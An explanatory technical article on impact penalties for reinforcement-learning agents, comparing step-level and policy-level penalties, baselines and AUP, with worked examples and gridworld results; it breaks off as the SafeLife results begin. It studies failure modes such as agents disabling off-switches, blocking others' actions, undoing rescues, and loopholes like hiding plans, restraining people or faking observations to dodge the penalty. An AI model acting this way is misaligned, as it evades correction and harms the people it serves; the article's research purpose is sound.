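# Step-level and policy-level impact penalties for agents whose policies depend on history

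## What an impact penalty compares

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward. It grows with how far the agent changes the world relative to a baseline, which is a state or course of events that represents the world without the agent's effects. Researchers proposed such penalties to address side effects. For example, someone who wants a robot to carry a box across a room will reward it for delivering the box, but will probably not mention the vase in the way or the many other things in the room that should stay as they are. An impact penalty discourages large changes in general, so the designer does not have to list every change to avoid. Most of the work dates from 2018 to 2021, and most of it is theory, with tests in toy worlds.

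Every impact penalty is based on a comparison, and the designer has to decide whether that comparison includes only the agent's latest action or its whole policy for choosing actions.

### States, actions and policies

The literature models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (complete descriptions of the world at a moment), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the world got there. Impact penalties also need a no-op, written ∅, which is the action of doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the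 agent off for one time step.

A room has six squares, in two rows of three. A robot starts in the top left square, its goal is the top right square, and a vase stands in the square between them. The robot can move one square at a time or do nothing, and driving into the vase breaks it. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it first arrives at the goal and 0 otherwise. Meanwhile, a person is carrying plates out of the room through a door that the robot cannot open.

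With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps from now is worth γᵏ times its original value, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the straight route earns its reward on the second move, for a discounted total of 0.9. The route around the vase earns its reward on the fourth move, for a total of 0.9³, or 0.729.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value function V(s) is the highest expected discounted reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first. At the start, moving right has a Q-value of 0.9, moving down has 0.729, and ∅ has 0.81, because the robot can still take the straight route after wasting one step. Moving right has the highest Q-value, so the best policy without a penalty breaks the vase.

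A policy may also use memory. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, define a policy as a function from the whole history of states, actions and rewards to a probability distribution over actions. The policy is Markovian if that distribution depends only on the current state, and non-Markovian otherwise. A robot that waits exactly three steps in an unchanging room and then leaves follows a non-Markovian policy, because the state is the same at every step and the robot must use its history to decide when to leave.

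This kind of memory does not help an agent earn more of an ordinary reward. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with γ below 1, every policy has a Markovian counterpart with the same expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and therefore the same expected reward. The counterpart of the three-step waiter (again with γ at 0.9) waits with probability 0.79 and leaves with probability 0.21 at every step. Their individual runs can still differ, because the original always leaves on the fourth step, while the counterpart may leave earlier or later. The result therefore covers any penalty that is a sum of terms for single state-action pairs, but not one that depends on the whole run or on everything the policy might have done.

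### The general form, and the weight λ

Krakovna and colleagues split an impact penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a deviation measure, which is the function that says how far the actual state lies from the baseline state. At each step the agent then receives

R(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where R is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ the state that the action led to, s′ₜ₊₁ the baseline state and d the deviation measure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use nearly the same formula and argue that it takes in most proposals in the literature.

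The weight λ, zero or more, sets how heavily impact counts against task reward. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against irreversible acts would forbid it. With a weighted penalty, a large task reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the small gain from a short cut does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

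The baseline in this formula is only a reference point for measuring impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses inaction this way, whereas other work uses it as a level of performance for judging the agent. The penalty measures only the distance between the baseline world and the actual one, regardless of whether the baseline world is good or bad.

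### Three baselines for one room

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In the room with the vase, this baseline correctly penalizes the robot for breaking the vase. But the plates are gone by the time the robot reaches its goal, and their absence counts as deviation even though the robot never touched them. The robot can lower its penalty by blocking the door. This is called interference. The agent prevents changes it did not cause, because they would count as deviation from the baseline.

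Krakovna and colleagues produced the behaviour in a gridworld with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt and a hungry person at the end of it. The agent could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it took the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with either of the two main deviation measures took the dish. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later defined the incentive to interfere exactly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). The incentive exists if some policy scores better than the baseline policy from the initial state when the task reward is set to zero and only the side-effect term remains.

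The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing since the start of the episode. At step four, the penalty compares the actual room with the room as it would be at step four if the robot had stayed in its corner. The plates are gone in both, so they make no difference to the comparison. Some authors instead imagine that nobody ever switched the agent on. This can differ from a run of no-ops, since a robot standing in a room may still affect what people do there.

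This baseline goes wrong if the task changes slightly, so that the person walking backwards with the plates is about to knock the vase over and the robot is rewarded for moving it to safety. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the intact vase counts as deviation at every later step. Once the robot has its reward, it can end the penalty by breaking the vase itself. Undoing an effect, including a wanted one, to bring the world back towards the baseline is called offsetting. In the 2018 experiments, some agents did much the same with a vase on a conveyor belt, taking it off for the reward and then putting it back. The deviation measure also mattered. Agents whose measure counted only irreversible losses left the vase off the belt, because removing it had added no penalty to offset.

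Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what the world would be like if the agent had done nothing in place of only its latest action. Once the vase is safe, it is safe in both branches of the comparison, so the penalty for saving it applies only once and the robot gains nothing by breaking it. The plates still cause no trouble, because the person carries them out in both branches. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, with a penalty that applies only to harmful changes.

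Both inaction baselines are flawed when doing nothing is harmful. A cleaning robot can safely stand still, but a car on a winding road would crash. Krakovna and colleagues themselves point out that if the no-op would wreck the car at any moment, spilling coffee on the seats adds nothing to the damage in the stepwise baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that this is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

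### Two ways to measure deviation

An impact penalty can measure deviation by whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase makes that state unreachable and triggers the full penalty, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to it.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, counts how much of the state space the agent has lost:

d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(Reach(s′ₜ; s) − Reach(sₜ; s), 0)

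S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. Reach(x; y) is the reachability of y from x. In the undiscounted version, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x under any policy. A discounted version also accounts for the number of steps needed.

For example, if we ignore the plates, the six-square room has eleven states: five with the vase whole, since the robot cannot share the vase's square, and six with the vase broken. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all eleven. After it drives through the vase, it can reach only six, so the undiscounted deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. Moving down to go round the vase leaves all eleven reachable, so the deviation is zero.

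The other main measure replaces states with goals. The attainable utility of a reward function is the most reward that the agent could collect from a state if it pursued that function from then on. The designer picks N auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and averages the changes in their attainable utilities:

d_AU(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ)|

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one auxiliary reward for each state. But relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility takes the absolute value of the difference and so counts gains too. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing an agent for becoming more capable with an example about shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utilities, and a measure that counts only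 losses does not penalize this. The 2018 paper's experiments support this argument for the initial inaction baseline, where agents with loss-only versions of both measures disabled the off-switch and those with absolute versions did not. However, an absolute measure also hinders changes for the better.

### Attainable utility preservation, with numbers

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, joins this measure to the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the agent's reward as

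R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each Qᵢ is the Q-value for one auxiliary reward function, so each term compares the agent's expected return under that function after action a with its expected return after doing nothing in the same state.

In the six-square room, one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that leaves the vase whole, and another gives 1 for every step that leaves the robot in the bottom left square. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10. The Q-values from the start are as follows.

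| First action | Q for the vase reward | Q for the corner reward | Average change against ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Right, into the vase | 0 | 8.1 | 5.45 |
| Down, towards the way round | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

Neither action earns any task reward yet, so with λ at 0.1 the AUP reward is −0.545 for driving into the vase and −0.05 for moving down. The penalty for moving down comes entirely from an improvement on one of the auxiliary rewards, because the robot is now nearer the corner which that reward favours.

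If we carry the discounted sum through to the goal and assume the robot does nothing after it arrives, the straight route is worth 0.9 − 5.81λ and the way round is worth 0.729 − 1.61λ. When λ is below about 0.04, the robot still breaks the vase. Between 0.04 and 0.45 it goes round. Above 0.45, the penalty exceeds the reward on every route to the goal, so the robot stays where it is.

Experiments showed the same pattern. In the 2019 gridworlds, side effects returned when λ was small. Those tests used an earlier formula, which divides the summed change by the total attainable utility after ∅. With that scaling, the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1. In the 2020 experiments, the agent stopped moving altogether once λ was large enough.

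Turner and colleagues hypothesise that an agent's prospects for different goals rise and fall together, which would explain how a penalty based on two arbitrary goals, or thirty random ones, could protect things people care about. Damage to the room hampers many purposes, probably including the designer's true one. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough in one of their gridworlds. The 2020 paper applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states built on Conway's Game of Life, using a single auxiliary reward that the system had learned from random exploration. On the task with randomly spawning cells, the AUP agent earned 111% of an unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On another task it removed only a quarter of the side effects. These results are decent evidence that the penalty is useful beyond small gridworlds, though the evidence on how much it helps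 is uneven.

The SafeLife experiments used different baselines in training and evaluation. In training, the penalty compared each action with a no-op at the same step. In evaluation, the side-effect score compared the pattern of cells at the end of the episode with the pattern that would have formed if the agent had done nothing from the start.

### The action or the policy

Those two comparisons can give different results for the same conduct. Krakovna and colleagues gave the standard example in 2020. A robot has to leave a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the robot closes the front door behind it. The plan of opening the door and then closing it is harmless. But if opening the door is judged by itself, with a simulated continuation in which the robot does nothing further (an inaction rollout), the vase breaks, and the robot incurs the penalty whether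 or not it closes the door afterwards.

An impact penalty can apply to each action or to a whole policy. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the forum post that first set out AUP, penalizes actions one by one to rule out offsetting. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider letting the agent choose a whole policy for a fixed period and comparing that policy with inaction over the same period. The robot would then have a reason to shut the door, but it would also have a reason to undo wanted effects before the period ended, and the comparison would miss harm that came later. They think this trade-off may be worth making over short periods, when the temporary effects of a task are mostly ones that people want undone, but much less so over long periods, when other people may already have built on what the agent changed.

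## Penalising an action and penalising a policy: the definitions

Suppose an agent follows a policy π and takes n actions, which lead it from state s₀ to state sₙ. A designer can measure its impact at three levels:

Step-level penalty: Σₜ d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Trajectory-level penalty: F(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ)

Policy-level penalty: D(π; π₀)

The step-level penalty is a sum with one term for each action. The state s′ₜ₊₁ is the stepwise inaction baseline, so each term isolates the effect of the latest action. The trajectory-level penalty is a function F of the states and actions that actually occurred. A simple choice for F is d(sₙ; s₀), the deviation of the final state from the first. The policy-level penalty compares all the trajectories π might produce with all those a baseline policy π₀ might produce, where π₀ is usually the policy of always choosing ∅.

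The step-level penalty requires the least information. The agent has to know its current state, the action it is considering and what would follow from ∅, but not how it reached that state. A trajectory-level penalty requires a record of the run, or whatever part of the record F uses, and the agent may need memory to keep the penalty low. A policy-level penalty requires the policy itself, including its choices in situations that never come up, and a model of the world that can predict the results of both policies.

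For example, a robot's policy might be to do its work but lock the door if anyone reaches for the off-switch. If nobody does, its run looks the same as a harmless robot's, so a trajectory-level penalty is the same for both. A policy-level penalty is higher for the robot that would have locked the door.

For an agent that maximizes expected reward, this difference may disappear. If D is the average of F over all the runs that might occur, the agent has the same incentives under either penalty, because the rare runs with a locked door already lower its expected reward. The incentives can differ when D compares averages. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to give away its tools or collect more, and its attainable utility for some goal moves from 10 to either 7 or 13. Every run changes the value by 3, but the average is still 10, so comparing averages with inaction gives a penalty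 of zero. A designer can avoid this by comparing the whole distributions of outcomes. One of the measures Naiff and Goel review allows this, since its deviation can be any divergence between random vectors that describe the actual and baseline worlds.

### A value that falls and recovers

A robot gets past a crate by pushing it in front of a cupboard, then pushes it back. Nothing else in the room moves, so attainable utilities stay the same when the robot does nothing. One auxiliary reward function rewards taking things out of the cupboard. Its attainable utility is 10 at the start, 7 while the crate blocks the cupboard, and 10 again at the end.

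The per-action sum is |7 − 10| + |10 − 7| = 6. The stepwise baseline for the second action is a room with a blocked cupboard, because the cupboard would stay blocked if the robot did nothing. Clearing the cupboard therefore adds the same penalty as blocking it. The start-to-end difference is |10 − 10| = 0, and so is the difference from a policy of never acting.

If the robot had left the crate in front of the cupboard, both penalties would have been 3. Tidying up therefore doubles the step-level penalty. A measure that counts only losses, like relative reachability, would give 3 in both cases, so the robot would have no reason either to tidy up or to avoid it.

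The per-action sum can never be smaller than the net difference. Let vₖ be the attainable utility after k actions. The net change vₙ − v₀ is the sum of the separate changes, and the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. This is the triangle inequality:

|vₙ − v₀| ≤ Σₖ |vₖ₊₁ − vₖ|

If U is the sum of all the rises and L is the sum of all the falls, the per-action sum is U + L and the net difference is |U − L|, so the gap is twice the smaller of U and L. The two penalties agree exactly when U or L is zero, that is, when the value only rises or only falls. For the crate, U and L are both 3, so the gap is 6.

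The six-square room with the vase, without the person with the plates, has examples of both cases. When the robot goes round the vase, it passes through the bottom left corner, which one of the auxiliary rewards favours. The attainable utility for that reward, measured as before by the Q-value of ∅, is 9, 10, 9, 8.1 and then 7.29. The per-action sum is 3.71 (without discounting) and the net difference is 1.71. On the straight route the values are 9, 8.1 and 7.29, so both penalties are 1.71. With several auxiliary rewards, the inequality holds for each one and therefore for their average, but the two penalties agree only if no reward's attainable utility both rises and falls along the route.

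The argument also works for any deviation measure that behaves like a distance. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines an attainable utility distance based on a distribution of reward functions and proves that it is a distance metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. This distance applies to probability distributions over states as well as to single states. A designer could therefore use it at the policy level to compare the states π is likely to reach with those inaction is likely to reach.

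The gap comes from the absolute values, not simply from penalising every step. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty, proposed by Charlie Griffin and co-authors in 2022, in which each step adds the new distance from the baseline and subtracts the old one. In the crate example with no discounting, the first push adds 3 to the penalty and the second subtracts 3. Over any run, the intermediate terms cancel and only the distance at the end remains, so the total is a trajectory-level penalty on the final state.

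A refund gives the robot a reason to clear the cupboard, but it also restores the incentive to offset. In the 2018 conveyor-belt tests by Krakovna and colleagues, none of the penalties with the stepwise baseline created that incentive.

### When the world moves by itself

In a static room, the state after one action is also the baseline for the next, so the terms form a chain and their sum is at least as large as the net difference from inaction. If the world changes while the agent does nothing, each baseline includes a step of drift that the previous term did not, and the simple one-step comparison no longer guarantees this bound.

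The original version of AUP restores the chain by waiting out the rest of the plan in both branches of every comparison. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives the example of an agent that plans to open a door, walk across a room and sit down:

| Action | Without the action | With the action |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Do nothing for three steps | Open the door, then do nothing for two |
| Walk across | Open the door, then do nothing for two | Open the door, walk across, then do nothing for one |
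| Sit down | Open the door, walk across, then do nothing for one | Open the door, walk across, sit down |

Each entry in the last column reappears in the middle column one row down. If the world is deterministic, the triangle inequality therefore applies again, and the three penalties add up to at least the difference between carrying out the whole plan and doing nothing for three steps. If the agent stops early, after any number of actions, the penalty so far is still at least the difference between stopping there and never having started, provided that both are measured at the end of the plan.

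### Splitting an action into smaller ones

The per-action sum depends on what counts as one action. If the robot has a single action for pushing the crate aside, passing it and pushing it back, the cupboard's value is 10 both before and after that action, so the penalty is zero. If the same movements take two actions, the penalty is 6.

Splitting an action can never lower the sum, again because of the triangle inequality. If a change from 10 to 7 passes through 8.5, the two smaller changes still add up to 3. If it passes through 8 and then 9, the three smaller changes add up to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. So a finer description raises the sum only when it reveals a change of direction, but there may be many such changes. If a motor repeatedly lowers a value by 0.1 and restores it, each repetition adds 0.2 and a thousand add 200, though the value ends where it began.

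In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner responds to the worry that almost every choice of granularity would make the penalty too lenient. If some coarse division of time produces appropriate penalties, dividing time further can only increase them. That version of AUP also scales its penalties by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. The reference action remains a single action when the others are split, so the scaling does not cancel the increase.

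This answers the worry about leniency well, as long as a suitable coarse division exists, but it does not help with excessive strictness. A designer who tunes λ on a robot that chooses an action once a second may find that the same λ stops the robot from working when it chooses a hundred times a second, even if its movements would be identical.

Turner found it intuitive that a penalty should be invariant to granularity but was not sure this was necessary, partly because finer actions only make the penalty stricter. He was also relying on a further test, intent verification, which heavily penalizes any action that does not itself advance the task. That test would probably rule out pushing the crate back as well. Penalizing the difference made by the whole plan would come closer to invariance, but Turner objected that this is not dynamically consistent, whereas he had proved that his per-action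 version is, under a fixed scale. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) instead attributes inconsistency to measures that optimize over the agent's possible policies, as attainable utility does, and not to the stepwise baseline.

In a later comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner tentatively reported a new version of the long-term penalty that seemed to converge to the same value however one divided the actions. He said that finer actions could no longer increase the penalty without limit. So he had come to see that effect as a problem, even though it errs on the side of caution.

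One simple alternative is to penalise only the largest deviation from the start at any point in the run. This trajectory-level penalty always lies between the other two in the static room.

| Attainable utility over the run | Per-action sum | Largest deviation | Start-to-end difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10, 8.5, 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10, 7, 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 10, 7, 10, 7, 10 | 12 | 3 | 0 |

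The largest deviation still increases if a finer description reveals a deeper dip, but small reversals no longer add up. The drawback is that once the robot has blocked the cupboard, it can block it again any number of times without further penalty.

### Plans that are safe only if completed

A plan may have little impact overall but begin with a step that would have a large impact if the agent stopped there. For example, an agent might open the door to leave the house, then shut it to keep the wind out. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists this as an open problem and credits the forum user cousin_it. The agent can apparently carry out some of these plans only with "some contortion", and Turner asked for a formulation that would avoid the contortion and still be safe if someone shut the agent down.

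In a mild case from the same post's experiments, an agent had to reach its goal without running over a dog. Stepping into the dog's path and then stopping would count as impact, so the AUP agent waited until near the end of its plan before crossing. Turner reports that people had predicted, early in the method's development, that AUP agents would avoid plans in which a lapse would do harm, even if the full plan was harmless. The agent was only delayed in that gridworld, but it might not do a task at all if the task requires passing through a dangerous state.

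However, it makes sense to penalize the dangerous first step, because the designer may want to shut the agent down halfway through, or one step may go wrong. Turner's example, also from 2018, is someone juggling bombs. A good enough juggler catches every bomb and leaves nothing changed, but few people would call the performance low-impact. Turner therefore wanted an impact measure to penalize plans that would have a large impact if the agent were disabled before finishing. He later stopped endorsing the list of requirements that included this one as a way to grade impact measures, but the objection to juggling bombs does not depend on the list.

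Suppose a juggling robot makes 100 throws, each followed by a catch, and a dropped bomb would reduce some attainable utility from 10 to 0. If the robot completes the act, the start-to-end difference is zero. If each step's comparison assumes that the robot does nothing afterwards, every throw adds 10 to the penalty, because the robot would drop the bomb. Every catch also adds 10, because doing nothing instead would have let the bomb explode. The total is 2,000. A policy-level comparison of averages depends on the chance of an interruption. If there is a 0.1% chance that the robot stops for good after any given throw, it has about a 9.5% chance of dropping a bomb, and the penalty is about 0.95.

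The start-to-end difference for the completed plan is calculated as if the robot will finish. The step-level sum is calculated as if the robot might stop immediately after any action, however unlikely that is. The policy-level penalty can be based on the actual risk of stopping. This seems the most sensible approach for both the bombs and the front door, but it relies on the agent's model. If the model leaves out the off-switch, the predicted chance of stopping is zero and so is the penalty.

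Step-level scoring can also fail to protect against the bombs. A robot that has just thrown a bomb could still catch it, so its attainable utility has hardly changed. A penalty that measures attainable utility immediately after the throw is therefore close to zero.

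## The case for scoring each action separately

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argues that penalizing each action separately prevents offsetting after the fact and keeps the agent dynamically consistent, meaning that at each later step it still prefers the plan it prefers now. He also argues that the method limits the damage if someone shuts the agent down halfway through a plan. He chose it even though a step-level penalty can double the penalty for tidying up and changes with how finely the designer divides the agent's actions.

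### The vase on the conveyor belt

A robot earns a reward of 1 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If nobody intervenes, the vase falls off the end at step 3 and breaks. The episode lasts 20 steps and λ is 0.01. One auxiliary reward function has an attainable utility of 10 while the vase is whole and 0 after it breaks.

The robot removes the vase at step 1. Under the initial inaction baseline, the comparison world contains a broken vase from step 3 onwards, so the intact vase adds 10 to the penalty at each of the last 18 steps. The total is 180, or 1.8 after weighting, which is more than the reward. If the robot puts the vase back at step 2 and the vase breaks at step 5, only steps 3 and 4 add to the penalty, which is 0.2 after weighting.

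If the stepwise baseline uses an inaction rollout long enough for the vase to reach the end of the belt, removing the vase adds 10 to the penalty, and leaving it alone afterwards adds nothing. Putting it back adds another 10, because the vase would have stayed whole if the robot had done nothing at that moment.

| What the robot does | Total, initial inaction baseline | Total, stepwise baseline |
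|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Removes the vase and leaves it | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Removes the vase and puts it back | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The best plan is to collect the reward and then destroy the vase under the initial baseline, but to leave the vase safe under the stepwise baseline.

### The offsetting lemma

Turner states a general lemma that no further action can reduce the agent's total penalty, whatever the agent has done so far. The proof is that each action adds a weighted sum of absolute values, which is never negative.

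Scoring each action separately prevents later actions from cancelling earlier penalties only if every term is zero or more. Griffin and co-authors proposed a penalty that subtracts the previous step's distance from the baseline at each step. It has negative terms, so it allows this cancellation.

The proof also assumes that a new action leaves the earlier terms unchanged. This can fail in the original AUP, which makes every comparison at the end of the plan. Suppose a robot wets a floor, which dries while the robot waits. If a new action lengthens the plan, it also lengthens the wait, and the term for wetting the floor might fall from 2 to 0. Turner's decision rule avoids the problem by making the agent plan to the end of a fixed period, or epoch, which he suggests might last 100 years. All plans then have the same length, with no-ops filling any gaps, so the term for an action depends only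 on what came before it and on the wait. Replacing a later no-op with an action can therefore add to the total but cannot reduce it.

The lemma applies to penalties before scaling. AUP divides them by an impact unit, the penalty for its small reference action, so an agent could lower its scaled penalties by inflating the unit. Turner blocks this with a penalty of 1.01 on any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. In his set-up, task utility lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, so a penalty above 1 always rules an action out.

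A robot may still put the vase back if its task rewards that. The lemma shows only that the penalty gives it no reason to do so. The penalty gives it no reason to make useful repairs either, which is why the robot in the crate example had no reason to clear the cupboard.

### The consistency theorem

The theorem on dynamic consistency needs the full formula. For a history h of actions and observations, AUP first defines

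u′(h) = u(h) − Σₖ Penalty(aₖ) / (N · ImpactUnit)

where u is the task utility and N is the impact budget that the designer allows. A plan that uses more than N impact units scores below zero, so the agent prefers to do nothing.

However, the agent makes a new plan at every step, and this formula would leave out the penalties for actions it had already taken. In Turner's example, a button carries a penalty of 0.1 per press, and the agent expects it to yield 0.5 in utility. The agent would never plan more than five presses, but if the button keeps yielding nothing, the agent can keep making new plans that leave out the penalties for earlier presses. Turner therefore also subtracts past penalties from every plan that contains an action other than a no-op. A plan made up entirely of no-ops receives the plain task utility u.

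According to the theorem, if the impact unit is constant, a plan has the same expected value at the start as it does after i of its actions. Those actions move the first i penalties from the future into the record of past penalties, so the total does not change.

The fixed unit matters because changing it partway through a plan would change the scaled penalties for the remaining actions. Suppose two actions each have a raw penalty of 0.1, N is 1, the unit is 0.5, and together the actions earn 0.5 in task utility. Each action's scaled penalty is 0.2, so the plan's net utility is 0.1. If the unit drops to 0.25 after the first action, the second action's scaled penalty rises to 0.4 and the plan's net utility falls to −0.1. Turner argues informally that recalculating the unit at every step would still be consistent, because the agent can predict the recalculation and account for it from the start,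 but the theorem does not cover that case.

The epoch must also have a fixed end. Turner thinks an agent that always looked the same distance ahead would be inconsistent, since each step would add new consequences to consider. And the equality holds only in expectation. An agent that learns something new may still change its plan, but it cannot expect its estimates to move in a particular direction.

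Turner's theorem also depends on a condition he does not state. The proof subtracts past penalties at both evaluations, but by his definition they disappear when only no-ops remain. Suppose the first action of a two-step plan raises task utility to 0.5, the second raises it to 1, and each incurs a scaled penalty of 0.3. At the start, taking both actions is worth 0.4 and taking only the first is worth 0.2. After the first action, continuing is still worth 0.4, as the theorem requires, but stopping is now worth 0.5 because the first penalty is no longer subtracted, so the agent abandons the plan it preferred.

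Subtracting past penalties from every option would remove this inconsistency. But subtracting the same amount from every option cannot affect the choice, so the agent would go back to pressing the button. The method is therefore consistent in a narrower sense than the theorem suggests, though it errs toward stopping early. Armstrong's separate challenge concerns agents that restrict their own later options.

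The comparison with a start-to-end penalty still favours Turner. When the robot plans to push the crate in front of the cupboard and back again, the start-to-end difference is zero. If it recalculates the difference halfway through, with the blocked cupboard as the new starting point, finishing the plan incurs a penalty of 3 and leaving the crate there incurs none, so it leaves the crate. A designer can prevent this by keeping the original starting point as the baseline, but then the robot can reduce its penalty by undoing its effects, even if one of them was rescuing a vase. Probably the best argument for step-level scoring is that a single penalty for net change tends either to make the agent change its plan halfway or to reward offsetting.

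### If the agent stops halfway

In every comparison in the original AUP, the agent waits through the rest of the plan. Turner argues that a waiting agent affects the outside world much as a switched-off agent would. The penalties for the first few actions therefore also measure what would happen if someone shut the agent down at that point.

Doing nothing scores at least zero, so the agent never chooses a plan whose scaled penalties it expects to total more than 1. No penalty is negative, so stopping early can't raise the total. In a deterministic world, the triangle inequality then guarantees that wherever the agent stops, the weighted total change in attainable utilities, compared with never starting, is at most the budget of N impact units. A start-to-end penalty doesn't guarantee this, as the juggled bombs show.

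The guarantee is only as reliable as the agent's predictions of what would happen during the wait. Machines the agent has started may keep running after it stops, and their effects count only if the agent's model includes them. Turner leaves open whether an impact measure should require such operations to stop when the agent does.

### Loopholes and intent verification

Turner lists several tactics that would reduce the penalty without reducing the impact, and he expects there are others. One is to set up the offsetting in advance. Suppose the robot first tilts a shelf so that anything on it slides off, then moves the vase from the belt to the shelf and collects its reward. The vase slides off the shelf and breaks, but it would also have broken by falling off the belt if the robot had done nothing at the moment it moved the vase. Moving it therefore adds nothing to the vase term. As long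 as tilting the shelf adds less than 10 to the penalty, this plan scores better than actually saving the vase, and the lemma does not rule it out because no total goes down.

An agent could also delay an impact until after the epoch ends. If people would react strongly to its plan and their reaction would count towards its impact, it could hide the plan or restrain them. It could also build a device that detects which utility function it is pursuing and shows it observations that score highly under that function. Its attainable utilities would then stay the same whatever it did to the outside world.

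Turner proposes intent verification as a remedy. In its simplest version, the agent receives a penalty of 1.01 for any action that does not make its task strictly more attainable than doing nothing would. Tilting the shelf does not help get the vase off the belt, so the robot would not do it. Turner suspects that all of these tactics include at least one step that would be penalized, provided the actions are small enough.

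The test may also rule out good behaviour. In the six-square room, moving down to go round the vase had a Q-value of 0.729 for the task, and doing nothing had 0.81. If the task utility is that discounted reward, the detour makes the task less attainable than waiting does, so it fails the test, while the straight route through the vase passes. If a task has no time cost and the robot can finish just as well by starting one step later, no action is strictly better than waiting until the deadline is close.

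For larger actions, such as going to a shop to buy food, Turner suggests allowing only what an agent with no impact penalty would do, and stopping when the plan's impact becomes too large. That would again exclude the detour around the vase, unless the designer also allowed actions that were nearly as good for the task. Turner acknowledges that even the simple version may be too strict, and says he would rather it be too strict than too lax. But an impact penalty is meant to produce detours like this one, so intent verification would need considerable work before it could close the loopholes.

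### The gridworld tests

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested variants of AUP in five small gridworlds. In Options, the agent irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner if it takes the shortest route to the goal. In Damage, a person paces across the route. In Correction, the agent can reach its goal only if it disables an off-switch, which otherwise ends the episode after two steps. Offset is the conveyor belt with the vase. In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not block it.

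Each agent saw a reward of 1 for completing its task. Its score also included a deduction of 2 for causing the side effect, but the agent did not see this deduction. The penalty used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, with γ at 0.996 and λ at 0.67. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and judged each action by simulating it and then doing nothing until step nine. The standard agent, which had no impact penalty, and model-free AUP learned by trial and error instead. Model-free AUP looked only one step ahead when it compared an action with doing nothing.

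| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
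| Standard agent | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The second row is the most useful here because that agent differed from full AUP only in its baseline. It failed only Offset, where it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. Relative reachability, which had the same baseline in this test, did the same. The starting-state agent blocked the pallet. The failures in Correction have other causes. Some comparisons miss a later shutdown, and some measures do not count staying switched on as an impact.

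These results are good evidence for the stepwise baseline, at least in worlds this small, but weaker evidence for scoring actions separately. All the AUP agents were penalized at every step, including the agent that put the vase back, and no agent in the experiment received a single penalty for its whole run. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's better results to its baseline and its absolute-value measure, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it had both.

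### The SafeLife results

In their 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues tested the one-step version of AUP in SafeLife, a much messier environment. They rewarded agents either for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Agents earned nothing for green patterns, and damage to those patterns counted as a side effect. An agent could disturb a pattern just by walking near it.

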